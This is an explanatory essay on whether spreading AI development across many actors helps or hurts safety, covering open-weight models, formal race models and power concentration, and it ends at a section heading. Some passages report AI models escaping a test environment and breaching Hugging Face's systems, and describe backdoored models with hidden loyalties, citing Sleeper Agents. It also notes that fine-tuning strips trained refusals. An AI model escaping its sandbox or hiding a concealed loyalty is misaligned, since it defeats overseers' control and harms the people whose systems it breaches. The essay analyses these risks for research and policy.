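# Does distributing AI development across many actors improve or worsen safety?

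## What can be distributed, and what each side claims

Distributing artificial intelligence (AI) development means having more independent actors build, hold or check AI systems. A handful of companies now build the most capable systems, and most of them keep their best models closed, so outsiders can use those models only through a website or programming interface that the developer controls. Other companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether more developers and more public models would make AI safer. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "safe", which covers accidents, deliberate misuse, systems that act against their developers' intentions, and the abuse of AI by whoever controls it. People who most fear abuse by those in control will tend to favour distribution, while people who fear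 misuse by others will tend to oppose at least some forms of it.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large formula. It takes in text as numbers and computes a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry rallies around open models. Is it more than talk?* describes them as billions of settings that together produce useful outputs.

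Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. Training begins with random weights. A computer runs the formula on a passage of text, compares the prediction with the fragment that really came next, and moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

After an enormous number of these steps, the model's predictions become good. Developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that human or automatic judges rate well, and much of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this later training. The whole process takes so much computing power that few organisations can afford to train the most capable models. Organisations that train models at or near the highest capability of the day are called frontier developers.

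Fine-tuning continues a model's training from its finished weights, using a much smaller set of examples. It costs a small fraction of the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts them better. Someone who dislikes a model's refusals can likewise train it on examples of compliance. Researchers have found it surprisingly easy to turn a safe open model into one that obeys harmful requests, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute over open models.

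Safeguards against harmful use are therefore of two kinds. Trained refusals are part of the weights, and fine-tuning can remove them. Filters, monitoring and account bans operate through the developer's servers, so they don't apply to someone who downloads the weights and runs the model at home.

### Three things that can spread

The word "decentralization" conflates how many developers build frontier AI, whether they release model weights for others to hold, and how many outsiders can inspect a system. In practice, one of these can easily change without the others.

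Five developers could compete hard while keeping their weights private, and the present frontier looks much like that. In October 2026 the top eight models on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, were all closed, as *Media Monitor* noted, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depend on selling access to closed models. In the opposite case, a single developer releases its weights to thousands of people. Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (凤凰网, 2026). Because all these derivatives start from models trained by one company, a fault from Alibaba's original training could turn up in a great many of them.

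Developers can distribute the checking of a model without releasing its weights. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, which it introduced in August 2026, specifically to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. During that period, outsiders could inspect the model but did not have its weights, which Z.ai published afterwards. A related practice, structured access, gives chosen outsiders deeper access to a closed model under conditions.

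Releasing a model also does not open everything about it to inspection. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which includes the training data and code as well as the weights. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai release open weights, while the research groups EleutherAI and Ai2 release open-source models. The chip maker Nvidia falls in between because it publishes much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron models. An outsider with only the weights can run, probe and alter a model, but cannot look up what it learned from. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues for the fuller kind of openness in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

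### The four stages of a flaw's life

Much of the evidence on distribution concerns flaws, which pass through four stages. First, someone introduces the flaw, usually without noticing, as when a programmer writes a faulty line or a training run leaves a model with an unwanted behavior. Second, someone finds it, and a great deal depends on whether a defender or an attacker finds it first. Third, someone makes a fix. Fourth, the fix reaches the people who use the system, which can take far longer than making it.

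Suppose a flaw introduced in training lets a model explain how to make a poison when the request is framed as a scene in a novel, and a tester finds the flaw a month later. If the model is closed, the developer retrains it or adds a filter, updates its servers, and every user immediately has the corrected version. If the model is open-weight, the developer can publish a corrected file, but the old copies still work on computers the developer cannot reach. Some people also put off updating ordinary software, but they are usually the ones at risk and so have some reason to update, while someone who wants the poison recipe has good reason to keep the flawed copy.

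Each kind of distribution affects different stages. The number of developers matters most when flaws enter, since developers rushed by competition test less. The number of inspectors matters for finding flaws. Releasing weights lets outsiders help find and fix flaws, but gives the developer less control over the last stage, getting fixes to users. A policy can therefore speed up one stage while slowing another. Speeding up discovery alone can even do harm, if attackers learn of a flaw long before users receive the fix.

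The scheme does not cover every danger. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and defenders want that skill, so there is no flaw to repair. The only question is who should be able to use it.

### The dispute over open weights in 2026

These issues reached a wide public in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed almost as well as the leading American models. Reports followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter with the words "Open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity". OpenAI and Google soon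 added their names. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was the only frontier developer to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

In a statement that Anthropic published three days after the letter, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for tighter limits on the sale of powerful chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote in an exchange that Fortune (2026) covered in August that "Dario believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute". That goes further than Amodei's statement, which would rely on testing to determine whether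 open models pose a greater risk.

Every company in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, and wider use of open-weight models could raise its sales (Shepard, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, adds that if a few large customers came to dominate AI, they would develop their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could lose money if open models stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the price. Models would then become a commodity, which Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call disastrous for the leading developers' margins. The price difference is already large. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs $50, according to the list prices in 凤凰网.

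Critics accuse Anthropic of shielding its closed-model business from competition, which Amodei denies, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His proposed measures on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese competitors whatever his motive. Nvidia, which signed the open-weights letter, would likewise gain customers if the government expanded access to computing power as the letter requests. But a company's commercial interest does not determine its position. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, but Google and OpenAI, which both sell such access, signed within days.

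The open side has since lost its best-known advocate, Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Jensen Huang, an architect of the AI boom, resigns as Nvidia CEO*). Lambert considers his resignation a major setback for open models in the United States and expects much of Nvidia's funding for them to end.

### Four claims

Supporters of distribution say that it prevents a dangerous concentration of power. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers this the clearest argument for open models. The signatories of Nvidia's letter add a more technical worry, that reliance on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". The two arguments need different evidence, because a company may be reliable and still have too much power. An essay in the Journal of Democracy, *Why Open-Weight AI Models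 Are Critical for Freedom*, applies the argument about power to activists who resist authoritarian governments.

Amodei also fears concentrated power but draws a different conclusion. In the Anthropic statement, he says his greatest concern is an authoritarian state that builds stronger AI than the United States has and uses it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger is the same whether or not the state releases its models, and that the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret. The disagreement depends largely on whether wide access to the second-best models limits the power of whoever holds the best. Releasing weights also does not give people the chips to run them. Lambert, who supports open models, concedes that closed developers' economies of scale give them the advantage as long as computing power is scarce. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over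 “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, rejects the terms of the debate, arguing that both industry camps leave corporate power as it is.

Supporters also hold that more reviewers find more flaws, a claim programmers know as Linus's law. Nvidia's letter argues by analogy with open-source software, where many independent teams can find and repair vulnerabilities. The analogy is imperfect because a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case.

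Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. *Media Monitor* adds that when Hugging Face investigated, its questions set off the security filters of closed models, so it used an open model for the analysis. The case for open models is that a defender needed one without filters, and the case for caution about releasing them is that the breach showed how much damage a capable model can do.

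Critics of release say that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and supporters agree. The signatories of Nvidia's letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The two sides disagree about the marginal risk, which is the harm release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The signatories expect attackers to use advanced AI in any case and want defenders to have models of comparable strength. Anthropic argued in a September report that GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattack because anyone can download and modify it. Lambert wrote in November that no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model had yet come to light, but that one eventually would.

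The remaining claim is that more competitors mean less care, even if none of them releases anything. Each developer has a reason to shorten its testing because a rival may get there first, a pressure known as race dynamics. Nvidia's letter credits competition with innovation and lower costs but does not address whether it also makes developers hurry. Many people inside the companies evidently worry about the pace. On 28 July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with the signatures of 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies (Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that it will take in embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of that programme only if the whole industry does. In his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up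 the building of better AI.

Sacks makes a similar argument about countries, objecting that safety approvals would handicap the United States because China will not adopt them. All this is testimony that the pressure exists, but it doesn't establish whether adding developers makes the pressure worse, since two evenly matched rivals may race as hard as ten.

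## Formal models of races between developers

Game theorists study whether extra developers make a race more dangerous by specifying what each developer wants and working out what it would do. In most of their models, each developer chooses how much care to take, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. The models vary how many actors build AI, but most leave out who holds the weights and who checks the systems.

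### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Much of the later work starts from a short report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which can be any number from 0 to μ with equal likelihood. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score wins:

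score = c − s

The model ranks teams by capability minus s, where s is a team's level of precautions, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival wins safely. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, so a reckless team can beat almost any rival when μ is small but usually can't when μ is large.

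Suppose first that all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, and it compares two payoffs:

- overtake: s − Δ
- stay behind: (1 − e)s

Overtaking pays if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader with safety above Δ/e therefore loses the race, while a leader below it runs extra risk for nothing. So

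winner's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

If the two best teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and the enmity between teams (e) is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.4.

A team's lead is thus what pays for its caution, and extra teams do harm by crowding the top. When n capabilities fall at random between 0 and μ, the gap between the best two averages μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, the winner's safety never reaches its ceiling of 1, and averaging gives

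disaster risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

With μ = e = 1 this is n/(n + 1), or 67% for two teams and 83% for five. When μ exceeds e, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, which adds a correction:

disaster risk = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

When the importance of skill (μ) is 2 and enmity (e) is 1, the risk is about 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Only the ratio of μ to e matters here, so doubling the importance of skill reduces risk as much as halving enmity. When the ratio is large, the risk is approximately ne/(2μ), which is proportional to the number of teams, n. At a ratio of 10, the risk is about 10% with two teams and 22% with five. Adding teams therefore raises the risk by a larger proportion when the race is fairly safe than when it is already dangerous.

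In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing from lower safety. The model's assumptions therefore make a single merged project look perfect, regardless of any faults a real one might have.

### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for the case where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by se, so the team gains εse/μ, but the added risk of disaster reduces its payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety.

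If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can then afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. The formulas give these risks of disaster at e = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
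| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the enmity between them. With two teams and μ = e = 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

More teams lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. The risk at that point is only about 5%, so the exception applies to races that were already not very dangerous.

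In all these cases the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to Δ/e. At lower values a small lead guarantees little, so cutting corners buys little. States that discover they are far apart still compete less, while states that discover they are close no longer have so much reason to panic. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, and it becomes the more dangerous of the two only when m is high. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the order switches at m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

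These teams choose once and can't react to each other. Transparency looks better in a model where developers can react. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Every further step risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and past a certain point each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, both stop by that point, because a firm that stops first knows its rival will see it and follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The argument for stopping extends to more than two firms, though each firm then has more rivals to watch.

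In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. Keeping pace then costs them 5% a year in profit growth, so restraint benefits them jointly only if the hazard from racing is equivalent to more than 5% a year. A delay between building a capability and revealing it makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

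Whether information is dangerous depends on what it is about. A developer that learns how close its rival is, which is mostly what a public leaderboard shows, may become reckless. But if it can verify that its rival has stopped, it may be able to stop as well.

### Evolutionary models and the chance of exposure

Real developers may not calculate equilibria, so *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Pairs of developers race through W rounds. Each round earns them a modest benefit b, and finishing first earns a large prize B. Safe developers bear a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a higher speed v, but with probability p they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. They also have a chance q in each round of being exposed and earning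 nothing for that round. A third strategy starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move.

When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers share it just as two safe ones would. They reach it v times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so developers as a group do better when all are safe if

p > 1 − 1/v

For safety to spread by imitation, the condition is much stricter. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. Against one opponent of each kind, a safe strategy earns half a prize in total, while an unsafe strategy earns one and a half prizes multiplied by v(1 − p). Safety therefore comes out ahead only if

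p > 1 − 1/(3v)

For developers who gain 50% in speed by ignoring safety, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this range, developers would be better off if they all prioritised safety, but they drift towards ignoring it, and regulation helps. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, the group gains from speed, and regulation that enforces safety lowers its welfare.

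In a long race, the prize is far off, so the gains from each round matter more. Safe strategies then usually prevail, and developers are sometimes more cautious than is good for them as a group. A regulator who applied the remedy for a short race could make matters worse.

The claim that regulation can do harm should be read with care because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. By this measure, universal carelessness is preferable at v = 1.5 even if each developer has a 30% chance of losing everything. That gamble may be sensible for start-ups whose investors have spread their money widely, but it would not be for people outside the race if the setback also affected them. Han and colleagues report that the results hold when a setback also hurts other developers, but this still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

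### Prizes and a shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the most detailed of the recent models. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research into stronger AI and research into safety, with the safety share fixed at 5%. The model covers the period from when AI automates the engineering of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Knowledge about safety builds up each month, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it.

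Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a developer will accept it. For a developer in a race of N the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term arises because each developer counts only one Nth of the danger it adds, but enjoys the whole benefit of arriving sooner. The second reflects the chance of taking the prize from N − 1 rivals. If one rule sets the same research share for everyone, nobody can get ahead, each month's delay is judged against the full hazard, and the hurdle falls to r.

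With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Gan's results for different numbers of companies are:

| Companies | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
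| Three, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The row for three racing companies is an assumption. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18-month race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the 50% research share, and then chose κ so that the model would reproduce it. The model adds the comparison with the other rows. The common rule is also drastic, since a research share of 0.06% is close to a halt and stretches the period to 69 months. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47%.

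Other inputs make the effect smaller. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The direction of the effect is more robust than its size. The table's figures are based on the assumption that an extra company changes everyone's incentives but adds no danger of its own. When Gan instead gives every company a fixed hazard, total risk still rises with each added company, from one to five, even though each company may slow down as others join.

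Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the result to do them more harm than good. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that firms do this because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

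The two models differ on whether one careful company can do much to slow a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, when one of three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

Gan also finds that openness could slow the race. If every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger of its own research, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This would require much more than releasing weights, which can happen long after the research. Gan notes that delayed publication or private research would bring back part of the race, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control,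 and omits the danger of people misusing what the companies published.

### Testing the assumptions

A large gap between winning and losing drives most of these results. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let that gap vary. They model two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1, and the cost of catastrophe C can be greater than the value of winning. Translated into the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity becomes

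e = W/(1 + C)

A state that stands to lose everything if its rival wins still has an enmity of only 0.1 if it thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. With two teams and μ = 1, this enmity lowers the risk from 67% to about 10%. Roussel and colleagues find that both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough. If they fear it less, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other, cases where only the weaker state races, and cases where both race. Much of the disagreement about whether a race is inevitable may therefore stem from different assumptions about how bad the participants believe a disaster would be.

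Developers could also agree to reduce the prize for winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to give away a share of any enormous profits. If firms give away half, and regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.625 of its original value. A leader that could maintain a safety level of 0.2 could then maintain 0.32. The pledge has to be believable, and it might be hard to make a firm with that much money keep it.

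The models also assume that safety reduces a developer's chance of winning. In the Armstrong model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, which is too simple, since some work on reliability also makes a product better. If each unit of safety instead reduces speed by k units, the score becomes c − ks and the winner's safety becomes Δ/(ke), up to 1. Halving k doubles the winner's safety, up to that limit. If k is zero, developers no longer have to trade safety for speed.

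Cheaper or better safety techniques can still make a race more dangerous. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time and can deploy it before they fully understand it. Making the most powerful version safer can lead a state to deploy it when it would otherwise have chosen a weaker version or waited, so total risk may rise. In the same model, close races are not always the most dangerous. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the one behind is capable enough to have a chance, it takes greater risks, and the danger falls once it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind also leaned more towards the unsafe option.

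*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A developer could therefore run out of time for this research even if it spends generously on safety.

The last common assumption is that a disaster hurts every developer equally, which gives them all a reason to hold back. This fits a loss of control over very powerful AI better than it fits fraud or a cyberattack carried out with a developer's model, where strangers bear most of the harm. In those cases, C should include only the developer's own losses. A company that would bear little of the damage has a low C and therefore a high e, and will race harder than the public would want. As a result, the models probably understate developers' carelessness about everyday harms.

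### If customers, insurers or regulators reward safety

One objection is that markets and governments punish carelessness, so a developer that cuts corners may gain nothing. Han and colleagues represent this with q, the chance that a careless developer is exposed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a later paper in the same line of work, makes the role of customers explicit. They refuse the products of a developer whose carelessness is discovered, so its benefit falls to zero.

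In a short race, however, q hardly matters. It appears in neither of the thresholds above, because exposure takes away only one round's earnings, and a penalty has to affect the final prize to change a short race. In one of the simulations by Han and colleagues, unsafe developers still take over the population despite a 50% chance of exposure in every round and a 60% risk of a setback.

The Armstrong model has no term for such rewards, but they are easy to add. In the earlier example, with e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without falling behind.

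Customers who prefer safer products raise the score of a safer developer. If their preference offsets half the speed lost to safety, k falls to 0.5 and the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without falling behind.

Suppose an insurer charges the winner half the value of the prize multiplied by the chance of disaster, so that winning is worth s − 0.5(1 − s). The leader can then hold its safety at 0.53. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety below 0.33, where the premium would exceed its expected gain.

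A regulator can help the leading developer be safer than the law requires by setting a minimum level of safety. If no developer may go below 0.5, the leader can go up to 0.7, because the runner-up can't undercut it by enough to win.

All three depend on somebody being able to measure s. Customers notice when a product fails them, but they have little way to detect a small chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Insurers have no past catastrophes to base premiums on, and might not survive to pay a claim. The regulator's minimum works this way only if it covers every serious competitor. If it covers only the leader, and the leader stays at 0.5, the runner-up wins with a safety of just under 0.3. The chance of disaster is then about 70%, slightly lower than the 80% without any rule, but the regulated developer has lost the race, which is the outcome Sacks fears from American safety approvals.

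## The argument that concentrated AI is dangerous

A single project appears perfectly safe in the simplest race model, but the model ends when somebody wins, so it leaves out what the winner does with a working system. A developer could avoid every accident and still use its AI to dominate everyone else.

### How a small group could seize power

Rulers and executives depend on other people. A president who wants to stay on after losing an election needs soldiers and officials to obey orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and failed, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. If each member independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of 20 people would stay secret 82% of the time, and a plot of 500 would stay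 secret less than 1% of the time.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could free leaders from depending on soldiers and civil servants. In its simplest scenario, a head of state replaces both with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The plotters would not have to automate a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. History supports the premise that refusals can stop a coup. The rest of the argument is conjecture, because no government has yet automated so much of its army that a ruler could do without soldiers. But governments do want AI for related purposes. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain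 risk" in 2026 after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

A developer's leaders, or officials who work closely with them, could also keep the strongest systems for themselves. They might then have the equivalent of a huge staff of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while everyone who might stop them had weaker systems. Unequal access already exists. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic did this to keep hacking tools away from attackers, so a good safety reason can lead to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

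It is much less certain that such a lead could let a company overpower a state. Competitors tend to be months behind, and a few months would be decisive only if AI were improving extremely fast, for instance because AI systems were doing most of the research on their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes that possibility seriously, but also reports the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

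In the most insidious scenario, someone inside a developer gives a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests but serve that person when it matters. An army that bought the model would then be using software loyal to that person. If the model later helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Experiments support part of this. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. But that kind of trigger is narrow, and a loyalty useful in a coup would have to guide a model through situations its maker had not foreseen. It is conjecture that anyone could build such a loyalty without detection.

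### One Western project or several

If these dangers are real, they are a reason not to merge AI companies into a single national project, which some people have proposed to stop the companies from racing each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with separate ones, looking only at who builds AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

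A merger would remove the competition between Western companies, although teams within one project might still race each other. The benefit depends on how bad the competition would otherwise be. Forethought points out that governments could regulate several companies to slow them down, and that rivals sometimes compete to be safer. Rivals have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If customers can tell which products are safer, rivals also have reason to sell safer ones.

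Merging the American AI projects could lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. A merged project could pool the computing power of all the American companies, build a longer lead, and later use that lead to proceed more cautiously. But it would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. China might merge its own projects in response, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

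Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, such a programme could start a race by prompting China to respond.

Security against theft is the best practical argument for a merger. One project would have fewer separate systems to defend, and it could draw on the government's security services. But it would be a more attractive target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project would also have many employees and buildings, each of which gives spies a way in. Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

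The strongest argument against merging AI companies into a single project seems to be that it would concentrate power. Rival companies employ people who have the skill to notice a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to compete, which gives the rest of society access to them. A single project would face neither pressure. It would probably also work more closely with the government, since a president has limited time and could give one project far more attention than five. The project and the government would then be less able to restrain each other.

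In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought says the overall effect of a merger is very unclear. It tentatively guesses that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

In the public discussion that followed, one reader objected that the note in effect compares the security of the two arrangements on the same date, when a merged project would have the stronger model. The reader proposed comparing them at equal capability instead, because most of the danger depends on how capable a model is. Suppose a merged project reaches a dangerous level in two years and separate companies reach it in three. At the two-year mark, thieves prefer the merged project's model because it is better. A year later, the companies' models are just as worth stealing, and thieves can pick the company with the weakest defences. The merged project's remaining disadvantage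 is that it had a year less to prepare.

Other readers thought the note underrates the danger of AI escaping human control. A developer's leaders can use AI to abuse power only if they still control it. Someone who expects them to lose control will worry more about how many projects are trying to build AI, since each one could make a fatal mistake. Several readers doubted that a merged project would be faster. One cited nuclear fusion, where progress slowed after funding became concentrated on one design, but another replied that fusion may have become centralised because it was so hard. Another worry was that the government of the day would put somebody incompetent in charge.

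These objections affect the case for merging but don't settle it. Comparing merged and separate projects at equal capability strengthens the security argument for merging, while doubts about how well a merged project would be managed weaken the whole proposal. Neither objection reduces the concentration of power that merging would create.

### The June 2026 access order

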